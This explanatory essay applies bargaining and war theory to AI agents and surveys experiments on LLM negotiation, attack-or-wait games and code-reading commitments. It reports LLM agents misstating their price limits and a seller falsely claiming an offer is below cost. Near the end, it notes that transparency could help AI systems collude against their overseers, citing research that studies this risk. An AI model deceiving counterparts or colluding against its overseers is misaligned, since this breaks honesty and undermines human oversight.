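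A costly signal can be more convincing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) gives the example of a country that mobilises its troops in a crisis. Because mobilising is expensive, it is evidence that the country cares about the outcome. It also makes the country more likely to win if a fight breaks out.

However, B can't always prove it is tough by sending a signal that lowers its own payoff. Suppose that once A knows B's type, the two share equally what they save by not fighting. A tough B then gets 0.425 and a weak B gets 0.3, so a weak B gains 0.125 by passing for tough. A tough B that A mistakes for weak will fight and get 0.35, so it gains only 0.075 by proving itself. If the signal lowers both types' payoffs by the same amount, a weak B will accept any loss that a tough B would.

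The signal has to be worse for a weak B than for a tough one. Suppose B can take a step, such as moving troops to the border, that has a 40% chance of starting a fight. A tough B expects 0.395 from this, more than the 0.35 it would get otherwise. A weak B would expect 0.295, slightly less than the 0.3 it gets by admitting it is weak. Only a tough B takes the step, so A can believe the signal. But A still ends up fighting 40% of tough Bs.

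### A limit on any set of rules

Better rules for bargaining can't always solve the problem either. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item and can't be sure that a deal is worth making. They proved that no set of rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade if both sides take part voluntarily, neither can gain by lying, and no outsider adds money. To keep both sides honest, the rules must reward each for not exaggerating, and these rewards add up to more than the trade is worth.

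The loss can be large. If the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the best possible rules allow a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. About 44% of worthwhile trades then fail, though these are the least valuable ones.

The theorem does not apply to the dispute between A and B, because a demand of 0.65 is acceptable to everyone and a rule imposing it would always prevent a fight. A fights only because it expects to do better by gambling. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's setting, no single price is acceptable to both sides whatever their private values.

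### What could AI agents prove about themselves?

AI agents may be able to prove things that people and states can only assert. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni suggest that advanced systems could let others inspect them or their copies. An LLM agent's private information, such as the highest price it may pay, is often written in its prompt. The agent could show the prompt to its counterpart, but the counterpart would need to know that the prompt was genuine.

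Secure hardware might provide that assurance. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) discusses trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read. They can also prove which program is running inside them. But this would only prove what the principal told the agent. A buyer willing to pay 90 can tell its agent that the limit is 70, and even a perfect inspection of the agent would then find a limit of 70.

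If B can prove its true cost of fighting, it may do so voluntarily. Suppose that cost could be 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and that B can stay silent but cannot fake a proof. A B with a cost of 0.05 will prove it to get a better settlement. A then infers from silence that the cost is at least 0.1 and raises its demand, so a B with a cost of 0.1 now wants to prove its cost too. This continues until only a B with a cost of 0.3 stays silent, and A can infer its cost from that silence. Economists call this unraveling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published versions of the argument in 1981.

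Unraveling can fail if proof takes a lot of resources, if A isn't sure that B is able to prove anything, or if the proof would expose a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates the last case with two countries on the verge of war. The second country has a weak point in one of two places. The first would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more from an attack on the wrong one, so it does not attack while it has to guess. Inspectors sent to assess the second country's army would also find the weak point. The second country therefore keeps them out even if its army is strong, and if the first thinks that army is probably weak, they go to war.

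The same can happen to a tough B in the earlier example. B would get 0.425 from a settlement if A believed it was tough. If the inspection also let A do 0.2 worth of damage, B would be left with 0.225, so it would rather fight for 0.35.

### Disclosure with conditions

B needs a way to reveal its strength only to an opponent that has already promised to settle and not to exploit what it learns. DiGiovanni and Clifton model this with programs that can read one another before they act. Each program checks whether the other is the one they agreed on. If it is, the program discloses its private information and carries out the settlement; otherwise, it discloses nothing and punishes the other side.

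They prove that such programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get while being punished by opponents who do not disclose their private information. This includes outcomes with no waste. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not apply because players that disclose information cannot lie about it, so the rules do not have to give players an incentive to be honest.

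Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni imagine one way to do this, in which each agent makes a copy of itself, and the copies inspect each other and send back only what the agents need to reach a bargain. Schlegel and Sun propose that secure hardware could then delete everything else so neither side could use it later. They note that researchers have found ways to extract secrets from such hardware, for instance by tracking how a program uses memory.

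DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an upper limit on what cooperation could achieve, and say current systems lack these abilities. The programs also have to make binding promises, so the proposal deals with hidden information by assuming there is no commitment problem. Because the theorem allows many settlements, the agents still have to agree on one.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni point out that even advanced AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other reliably. An agent that stops to build a more transparent successor could fall behind its rivals. And an agent's willingness to fight might be so complicated that others could discover it only by running simulations that take a lot of computing power.

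### When the ability to disclose does harm

The ability to prove one's strength can be a disadvantage. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker that chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The table lists the defender's payoff first.

| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
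|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |

If the attacker knows nothing about the defender's strength, it expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking. So it launches a minor attack, and the defender gets 2.

The outcome changes if we add an AI that knows the defender's strength, acts in the defender's interest and can publish proof. When the defender is strong, the AI publishes the proof, the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. But the attacker now takes silence as a sign of weakness and responds with a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The AI could avoid this by making a binding promise in advance never to reveal anything. Without one, it will always have a reason to publish proof when the defender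 is strong.

Disclosure removes the only costly conflict in this game, the minor attack on a strong defender, which both sides would have preferred to avoid. The major attack on a weak defender is far worse for the defender, but it isn't a costly conflict as defined here because it gives the attacker its best possible result. Removing hidden information can therefore eliminate conflict that both sides would rather avoid and still make one of them much worse off.

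Private advice can also hurt the party that receives it. In another of Mattsson and colleagues' games, the AI tells only the defender about the state of the world. The attacker knows that the defender has this adviser and changes its move in response, which lowers the defender's payoff from 3 to 2. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a broader class of games. In some equilibria, a party that can disclose evidence does worse than if it could not.

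### How often do LLM agents miss a possible deal?

Most experiments with LLM agents and private information involve buying and selling, where both sides get nothing if the talks fail. When the buyer's highest acceptable price is above the seller's lowest, a failed negotiation is a conflict that leaves both sides worse off than a deal at a price in between.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15,000 negotiations between five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither side knew the other's limit, and in a third of the negotiations no deal could benefit both. When such a deal was possible, the models reached one 86% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and whether it was buying or selling.

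High opening demands did not necessarily lead to more failed deals. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs, and it then made large concessions. It got the largest share of the gains and closed the most deals. Unlike A in the worked example, o3 could lower its demand after a refusal.

Agents that reach agreement can also lose some of the gains by taking too long. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models negotiate supply contracts in which only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. The agents agreed in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations, but took an average of 2.98 rounds, while rational players would have needed 1.25. Under the penalties Liang and Xu set for waiting, the delay used up between 21% and 34% of the possible gains.

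Some of these agreements were mistakes. The least capable models in Liang and Xu's experiment accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. When Bergemann and colleagues made a beneficial deal impossible, GPT-4.1 still sold to o3 at a loss 11.5% of the time. An agent that accepts deals it should reject will have few failed negotiations, so a low failure rate doesn't show that it has overcome the problem of hidden information.

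### Is hidden information the cause?

Neither experiment shows whether hidden information caused the failures and delays, because neither compares the results with negotiations in which the agents knew everything. Two other experiments make this kind of comparison.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In some negotiations both agents knew each other's limits, in some only one did, and in others neither did. The models reached a deal in 97.5% to 100% of negotiations in every condition, so hiding the limits made almost no difference to how often they agreed.

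But the setup made agreement easy. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was always between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's was always between $2.10 and $3.00. Agents that did not know the other's limit still knew its range. A price of $2.10 was therefore always acceptable to both. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not apply when such a price exists, and a cautious agent has no reason to fail to reach a deal.

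Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, came closer to isolating the cause. They tested ten models on the same negotiations and changed only what the agents knew. In one condition, the agents knew a profitable deal existed but didn't know the other side's limit. In another, they knew both sides' limits exactly.

Some models agreed more often when they knew exactly how much the other side would accept. With at most four messages, GPT-5.1 made a deal in 70% of its negotiations without this information and 93.3% with it. With six messages, Grok 4.7 went from 80% to 100%. Each percentage comes from only 30 negotiations, but the increases are what the theory predicts.

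The deals also became much less equal. Erdogan and colleagues scored each one from 0, when one side took all the gains, to 1, when the two sides shared them equally. GPT-5.1's average score fell from 0.84 to 0.24, the score for a split of about 94 to 6. Under full information, A would likewise take 0.65 from a tough B and 0.9 from a weak one, leaving each with no more than it would get by fighting.

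In auctions, full information made outcomes worse. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price, with no chance to revise it. When they knew everyone's exact values and costs rather than only how these ranked, nine of the ten models achieved less of the possible gain. Claude Opus 5.5's share fell from 94.6% to 64.1%. Sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less, so many profitable trades did not happen. The agents knew one another's values and costs, but not what prices the others would submit.

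The effect of information also depends on who receives it. In a separate set of trades, Erdogan and colleagues gave the exact values to a mediator, another instance of the same model, which proposed a trade that each side could accept or reject. The mediator achieved nearly the largest possible total gain. When the agents negotiated directly, they did worse on average with the exact values than with a simple ranking. The comparison is imperfect because the mediator aimed to maximise the total gain, while each negotiator aimed to maximise its own.

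### Do the agents bluff?

AI agents do mislead each other about their limits in negotiations, though seldom with an outright lie. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how honest agents were about their own limits, from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete openness). When one agent knew both limits and the other did not, the informed agent scored between 1.0 and 1.3 on average, near the level for claims that are misleading but technically true. But in one negotiation, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller stated a minimum price about a dollar above its real one.

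Bluffing did not seem to help. Theory predicts that the better-informed agent will get more of the gains, but in this experiment it got less with all five models. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed agent made a more extreme opening demand and the informed one moved towards it.

A bluff can also ruin a deal. In a negotiation that Erdogan and colleagues describe, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer was willing to pay up to 26.6. The buyer offered 25. The seller noted in private that this would give it a profit of 2.6, but told the buyer that 25 was below its cost and asked for 34. The buyer concluded that the cost was probably above 25 and made a final offer of 26. The seller rejected it, again claiming it was below cost, and both got nothing.

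The seller had a rational motive for the first false claim, since it might have brought a better offer. The final rejection makes no sense for an agent that wants profit, because it gave up a certain gain of 3.6 with no chance to make a counteroffer. Hidden information explains why the agents were still so far apart near the end, but not why the deal failed on the last message.

Training for profit may make such failures more common. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as possible as both buyer and seller, it became less honest as a seller and closed fewer deals against itself. Its messages stayed polite while its prices went beyond what the other side could accept. Small models that Bergemann and colleagues trained to imitate a stronger bargainer also closed fewer deals, though their share of the gains roughly doubled. After further training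 with rewards, they closed more deals again but got a smaller share.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments both lets agents fight and keeps each agent's losses from fighting private. Chupilkin's agents can attack, but he leaves unequal information to later work. Payne's models could hide their accidents, but every game used the accident rule, so there are no games without it for comparison.

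The dispute between A and B would make a suitable test. An experimenter could award points for the prize, subtract points for any fight, and tell A how likely B is to be weak. A should leave B slightly more than B would get by fighting, so that B has a clear reason to accept. If A is rational, it will make the safe demand when B has a 20% chance of being weak and the risky demand when the chance is 60%. There should then be no fights in the first case and fights in 40% of games in the second.

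The most important comparison is with games in which A can see B's cost. If the fights disappear in those games, hidden information caused them, but if they continue at the same rate, they have another cause. If A makes the risky demand even when B is weak only 20% of the time, A is not weighing the risk correctly.

The experimenter could then let B send a message without proof, which should make no difference if both players are rational. Letting B prove its cost should prevent the fights. But if the same proof also exposed a weak point that A could attack, a tough B should refuse to give it, and the fights should return.

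## Can AI agents fight even when nothing is hidden?

Two agents can know everything about each other's strength and still fight, because one of them might later want to break the deal that both prefer to fighting. This is called a commitment problem. Proof of strength can prevent fights caused by hidden information, but it does not solve commitment problems.

Powell thinks hidden information explains some wars poorly. In the usual models, a state that knew exactly what its rival would accept would always concede it, however much that was. But Britain made concessions in the 1930s while it was unsure what would satisfy Hitler, and moved towards war as it became more certain. Hidden information also explains long civil wars poorly. Fearon observed that after a few years both sides usually know each other's strength and resolve well, yet many of these wars continue.

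### Why a promise can fail

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest case. Both players would sign a binding contract to cooperate if they could, but without one, both have reason to defect.

An advantage from attacking first causes a similar problem. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, each loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, and the first to attack wins with probability 0.7. A surprise attack is worth 0.6 to either agent, and no division of the prize can give both 0.6. If A starts a war, A expects 0.6 and B expects 0.2, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gives A 0.7 and B 0.3. But B could get 0.6 by attacking first, so A can't rely on B to keep to that split. If the first to attack won with probability only 0.55, a surprise attack would be worth 0.45, and both would prefer an even split.

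Drawing lots for an indivisible prize leads to the same problem. In the original example with 100 units, if A loses the draw, it has nothing, and a fight is still worth 50 to it. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves two companies the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court afterwards. Fearon had treated indivisible prizes as a separate explanation for war.

### When power shifts

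Powell's main argument is about changes in power over time. Suppose a declining agent, D, and a rising agent, R, must divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A fight in the first period settles who gets both prizes, and any fight reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. D would win a fight with probability 0.7 in the first period but only 0.2 in the second.

If D fights now, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.05 = 1.35. If it waits, it can get at most the whole first prize, which is worth 1, in the first period. In the second period, R expects 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75 from fighting, so R will leave D no more than 0.25. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.25 to D, which is less than 1.35, so D fights.

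R expects only 0.3 × 2 − 0.05 = 0.55 from this fight. Both would do better if D took all of the first prize and 0.4 of the second, which would give D 1.4 and R 0.6. R would be willing to promise this split, but in the second period it could get 0.75 by fighting and only 0.6 by keeping its promise. D can predict that R would break the promise, so it attacks while it is still strong.

A smaller shift would not cause a war. If D's later chance of winning were 0.3, R could credibly leave it 0.35 of the second prize. Peace could then be worth 1.35 to D, the same as fighting, so a settlement exists when the later chance is 0.3 or higher. A settlement also exists at a later chance of 0.2 if fighting costs each side 0.1 instead of 0.05.

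Powell's general condition for war is that the shift in power exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, R can secure 0.55 by fighting now and 0.75 by fighting later. This rise of 0.2 is larger than the 0.1 that a fight now would destroy, so war follows. When D's later chance is 0.3, both amounts are 0.1, so the condition is not met.

The same condition explains why first-strike advantages are dangerous. A side that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the rival. The condition also applies to disputes over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Fearon found that if each small concession shifts power only slightly, one side can keep demanding more and the other will keep giving way without a war. But a concession that causes a sudden jump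 in power, such as giving up a mountain pass, can start a war. In Powell's version, if fighting destroys a tenth of the value at stake, war is certain only if the chance of winning jumps by about 11 percentage points.

Peace can also be too expensive to maintain. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. Powell treats this as a separate mechanism because it depends on the cost of arming and can cause war even if power never shifts.

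Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni point out that an agent that is gaining power could prevent an early attack by binding itself to stay weaker or to compensate its rival. Power might shift faster between AI agents than between states, because a developer can replace an agent's model with a much stronger one in a day.

### Attack or wait

Chupilkin's attack-or-wait game tests the simplest form of the problem, because no agent can make a binding commitment not to attack. Each of the 320 games used copies of a single model, and each model played 20 games of each version. Any attack counts as a war, and the table shows the share of games that ended in war.

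| Version | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Claude Sonnet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, length unknown | 95% | 90% | 75% | 0% | 65% |
| Three agents, length unknown | 100% | 100% | 95% | 30% | 81.3% |
| Two agents, told there are ten periods | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two agents with public messages, length unknown | 90% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 42.5% |

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the rules. In the basic version, the war rate ranged from 0% to 95% across models. The rule changes moved every model in the same direction, except that messages made no difference for Sonnet, which had no wars to prevent. Some of the differences are tiny, such as GPT-5's fall from 95% to 90%, which is a single game.

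In theory, agents that know when a game will end should attack in the first period. In the last period there is no future to protect, so attacking is better whatever the other agent does. If both will attack in period ten, neither has a reason to hold back in period nine, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. Gemini wrote in its private log that it would "use backward induction" and then worked through these steps. Of the 80 games with a known end, 60 ended in the first period and only one in the last. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 also escalated further when it knew the deadline.

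When the length is unknown, the rational choice depends on whether the gains from several peaceful periods add up. The prompt ranks the outcomes but does not specify this. If only the final outcome counts, an immediate attack is never worse than waiting. But if the gains add up, an attack gives up the benefits of future peace. With the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, ten periods of peace are worth 20, while a successful surprise attack in the first period is worth only 3. The game then resembles a stag hunt, where restraint is the better choice for an agent that trusts the other enough.

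Sonnet treated the gains as adding up across periods. It waited in the first period "to signal cooperation", and later described an attack as giving up a stream of second-best outcomes for a single best one. GPT-5 often considered only one period and chose the action that avoided the worst payoff. Some of the difference between the models may therefore reflect how they read the rules rather than how aggressive they are.

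### What the war rate hides

The 51 wars that began in the first period of the basic version may have been pre-emptive, but they were not spirals. In the three-agent version, GPT-5's reasoning included the line "if any would attack, attacking avoids my worst", but it also included the point that attacking peaceful agents would bring its best outcome. Fear and greed both favour an attack in this game, so we can't tell from the timing which of them led to it. An experimenter could separate the two motives by making mutual restraint the best outcome, which would remove greed as a reason to attack.

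The war rate also combines mutual attacks, which are costly conflicts, with one-sided ones, which are not.

| Version | Wars | Wars in which every agent attacked | Share of all games | Agents that attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, length unknown | 52 | 27 (52%) | 34% | 49% |
| Three agents, length unknown | 65 | 33 (51%) | 41% | 62% |
| Two agents, told there are ten periods | 80 | 52 (65%) | 65% | 83% |
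| Two agents with public messages, length unknown | 34 | 7 (21%) | 9% | 26% |

In another 18 of the three-agent wars, two agents attacked and one did not. The ranking leaves it unclear how the two attackers should value this outcome. If they liked it less than peace, 78% of the three-agent wars were worse than peace for everyone.

Adding a third agent makes war more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because a single attacker is enough to start one. Here the agents also became more aggressive, with 62% of them attacking, compared with 49% in the basic version.

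Allowing messages cut mutual attacks from 27 to 7, while one-sided attacks rose from 25 to 27. Chupilkin concludes that communication is especially effective against mutual first strikes. But this pattern may simply result from fewer agents attacking. The share of agents that attacked roughly halved, and if two agents choose independently, halving each one's chance of attacking makes a mutual attack a quarter as likely. A larger share of the remaining attackers then face a peaceful opponent.

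It's also doubtful that the messages themselves prevented wars. Agents could read a message only in the period after it was sent, and 33 of the 34 wars in this version began in the first period. The drop in first-period wars from 51 to 33 therefore can't be due to anything the agents told each other. They may have held back because they expected to talk later, or because a prompt that mentions public messages makes cooperation seem more natural. Messages also had little chance to prevent later wars, since only one war in the basic version began after the first period.

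GPT-5 proposed a rule that any agent wanting to end the peace must announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND" one period in advance. Nothing enforced the rule, and following it meant giving up a surprise attack, so an agent that wanted to attack had a strong incentive to break it. GPT-5 made such proposals in 29% of its messages, but it argued openly for attacking in 49%.

Chupilkin also classified the agents' private reasoning by the phrases it contained. In the basic version, 51% of the entries were about cooperating in a game of unknown length and 28% were about precaution or pre-emption. When the agents knew when the game would end, 27% of entries used backward induction, up from 1%. When they could send messages, 14% were about trust or signalling, up from 5%. But an agent wrote one entry per period, so long peaceful games contributed far more entries than short wars. The 28 peaceful games in the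 basic version produced about 84% of its entries.

Chupilkin leaves shifting power and indivisible prizes to later work. The example with D and R could be used to test whether LLM agents reason as Powell expects. If they do, D should attack when its later chance of winning is 0.2 and settle when it is 0.4.

### How software could keep a promise

States have no higher authority to enforce their treaties. Software agents may not need one, because others can inspect their code before it runs.

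Dafoe and colleagues point out that a binding promise solves the prisoner's dilemma only if it is conditional. If A binds itself to cooperate no matter what, B gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, so it defects. If A binds itself to cooperate only if B does, B gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Conditional promises are harder to make binding, and in human society they mostly take the form of agreements that every party must accept.

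In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed that players submit programs that read each other's code and then choose a move. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can gain by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot in a prisoner's dilemma, each gets 2. A player that switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round.

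CliqueBot is fragile because it defects against a program that behaves exactly as it does but has one variable with a different name. A more robust program, DupocBot, searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. No program can exploit DupocBot, since it cooperates only when it has proved that the other program will too.

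Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if they search far enough, even though each is waiting for proof about the other. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a statement has a proof whenever we can prove that the statement is true if it has a proof. "Both copies cooperate" meets this condition, because if it had a proof, both copies would find the proof and cooperate. A proof therefore exists, and the copies will find it if they search far enough.

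Programs are only one way to make conditional commitments, and the commitments have to be compatible. If A promises to do whatever B does, and B promises to do whatever A does, they can keep their promises by both cooperating or both defecting. If B instead promises to do the opposite of A, they can't both keep their promises. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids such circular commitments by using a set of simple commitment devices. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) identifies this as the main difference from Tennenholtz's approach.

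Kalai and colleagues prove that with these devices, two players can reach, in equilibrium, any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it can secure for itself. In the example of shifting power, D could get 1.4 and R 0.6, since each would get less by fighting. But R's commitment would have to remain binding in the second period, when R is stronger and would like to escape it.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni suggest that advanced AI systems might do this by building a successor system whose goal is to carry out their treaty. R could hand the successor control of the second prize and of R's means to fight for it, and the successor would give D its 0.4. Both sides would need to trust the successor before they gave up control, and R would have to hand over control before it became strong enough to refuse.

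### What stands in the way

A program's code is a reliable promise only if the same code later runs. Schlegel and Sun warn that a party may be unable to inspect all of the code, or that someone may change it after the inspection. The operator of an LLM agent can change its behavior after inspection by editing its prompt or switching to another model.

An LLM agent is also much harder to read than CliqueBot, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers inside a neural network, which other agents can't interpret directly. Even with ordinary code, no general method can determine how every possible program will behave. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tries to get around both problems by having LLMs write their strategies as readable code and interpret each other's. This gives up the certainty of a proof, and it applies only if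 the agent leaves its decisions to the code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that agents may be unable or unwilling to reveal their strategies or source code.

Even perfect transparency does not guarantee peace. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing its program alone. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni warn that a better ability to make commitments may also encourage agents to make more threats. Agents may also bind themselves to incompatible demands.

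People may not want agents to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues study these programs because they worry that AI systems could collude, for example when one is supposed to report another's misconduct. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, agents that knew more about each other could sustain more cooperation. The same transparency that helps rival agents avoid a fight could also help them work together against the people who oversee them.

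### Can LLMs use each other's code?

Before LLMs, programs made little use of their opponents' code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's code. The top three programs ignored the code and played at random.

LLMs are much better at reading strategies. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that involved chance were harder to predict. Newer models would probably do better, but a conditional commitment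 requires the harder task of predicting how another program will respond to the model's own.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. After each ten-round match, each model saw its opponent's program and wrote a new one. Models told to use deception did not do substantially better than their opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and came to rely on variants of tit for tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

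This is weak evidence that LLMs can use code to make commitments. The programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first match and much less afterwards. Each match lasted ten rounds, so programs could also sustain cooperation without reading any code, by punishing a defection in the next round. A single-round match would be a better test.

In Glass's own experiment, one player makes a single decision, either to split a sum equally with another player or to keep all of it. Each player's strategy is a short document in plain language. An LLM judge reads both documents and decides which choice the first player's strategy implies. Among nine strategies, the most successful shared with anyone who would share with it, and the least successful always kept everything.

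When two players each promise to share only if the other would, their promises are consistent with both of them sharing and with both of them taking. The judge chose sharing, so the cooperation depended partly on the judge, and agents that interpreted the documents for themselves might not agree. Two other models made the same decision as the judge in 97.5% and 96.3% of the 81 cases, which suggests that disagreements would be uncommon with documents this simple. As with programs, everyone taking is also an equilibrium.

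Agents may cooperate even when they know very little about each other. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Without this information, all but one almost always defected. When given a score, six of the nine went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating by 80%.

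Some models treated the score as the probability, s, that the other player would make the same choice. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth 2s and defecting s + 3(1 − s), so cooperating is better when s is above 75%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score and tended to reason that it had no control over the other player's decision.

A similarity score doesn't commit an agent to cooperating, however, and models can trust it too easily. Gemini and Claude still cooperated at high scores when the researchers said the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma largely ignored such scores, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. An opponent that knew this could claim to be similar and then defect.

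## Can agents that only want safety provoke each other?

Two agents can end up in conflict even when each wants only to be left alone. Each takes precautions that look threatening to the other, which responds with precautions of its own. This differs from a commitment problem, in which agents distrust each other because each would gain by breaking a deal.

### Precautions that look like threats

A person can put bars on the windows without making anyone else less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), points out that states often can't do this, because many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary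 argued that it could expose Britain to invasion, while no British fleet could do the same to Germany. The British often overlooked that their own navy could already cut off Germany's trade and colonies.

In a security dilemma, agents that only want safety provoke each other because the steps one takes to protect itself make the others less safe. This could happen between software agents too. For example, a purchasing agent might stockpile a scarce part in case supplies run out, leaving its rivals more exposed to a shortage. Jervis compares the dilemma to a stag hunt, in which both players prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome and abandon it only out of fear.

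His spiral model, from a 1976 book, adds misreading to the dilemma. Each side overestimates the other's hostility and relies on threats to protect itself, which seem to confirm the other's fears. The usual example is the approach to the First World War. In the deterrence model, which draws on the Second World War, the danger is an aggressor that underestimates how willing others are to fight. It takes their concessions as weakness and demands more.

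The spiral and deterrence models lead to opposite advice, which MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarise as conciliation under the first and unyielding policies under the second. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, argues that people who disagree about which model to use mostly disagree about what the other side wants. This matters because the better choice depends on what the rival will do. In the earlier stag hunt, restraint yields 3 and attacking yields 2 if the rival holds back, but restraint yields 0 and attacking yields 1 if the rival attacks.

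Either error can be disastrous. In the 1930s the British tended to see Hitler as a leader with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of how they thought the First World War had started. Jervis thinks their policy would have suited a Germany that was content with the existing order.

According to Good Authority, a political science site, most scholars accept that both models explain some wars, but the literature gives little guidance on when each applies. The MIT notes offer some conditions. Firmness is safest against a state that knows it is the aggressor, because such a state will see any concession as weakness. A state that sincerely considers its demands legitimate is less likely to see concessions that way. Concessions are also riskier if the rival is strong or can use what it gains to take more.

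### One step of a spiral

Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is peaceful. A peaceful B holds back unless it has lost trust in A, while an aggressive B always attacks. If a peaceful B would still trust A, holding back is worth 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 to A and attacking is worth 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.6, so A holds back.

Then A sees B arm. Peaceful agents arm half the time, as a precaution, and aggressive ones arm 90% of the time. The chance that B is peaceful and arms is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the chance that it is aggressive and arms is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A's estimate of the probability that B is peaceful falls from 60% to 0.30 / 0.66, or about 45%. Holding back is A's better choice only when that probability is above 50%, so A stops holding back.

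B may be peaceful, and if it saw that A did not arm, its belief in A's good intentions would rise to 88%. But B can work out that its own arms have alarmed A and that A will now attack, so B attacks too. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) stresses that peace requires trust on both sides, so one frightened agent is enough to end it.

If two peaceful agents each arm half the time, at least one will arm in 75% of their meetings, and those meetings will end in conflict. The table shows how the conflict rate changes with how often peaceful agents arm. The other numbers stay the same, and every meeting that involves an aggressive agent counts as a conflict.

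| How often peaceful agents arm | Chance that an agent seen arming is peaceful | Meetings of two peaceful agents that end in conflict | Share of all conflicts that are between peaceful agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 19% | 10% |
| 50% | 45% | 75% | 30% |
| 80% | 57% | 0% | 0% |

Arming does the most harm when peaceful agents arm at an intermediate rate, because it is then common and still frightening enough to destroy trust. If they seldom arm, arming is very alarming but rare, and if they nearly always arm, it reveals little. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe a similar effect in their model, and credit Fearon with the point that signals of middling quality can be the most dangerous.

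The result also depends on how much an agent loses if it holds back alone. Jervis considers the fear of this loss the strongest force behind the security dilemma. If an agent that held back alone got 0.5 instead of 0, restraint would be the better choice whenever the chance of a peaceful rival was above one third, and A would still hold back after seeing B arm.

### Does a spiral need a bias?

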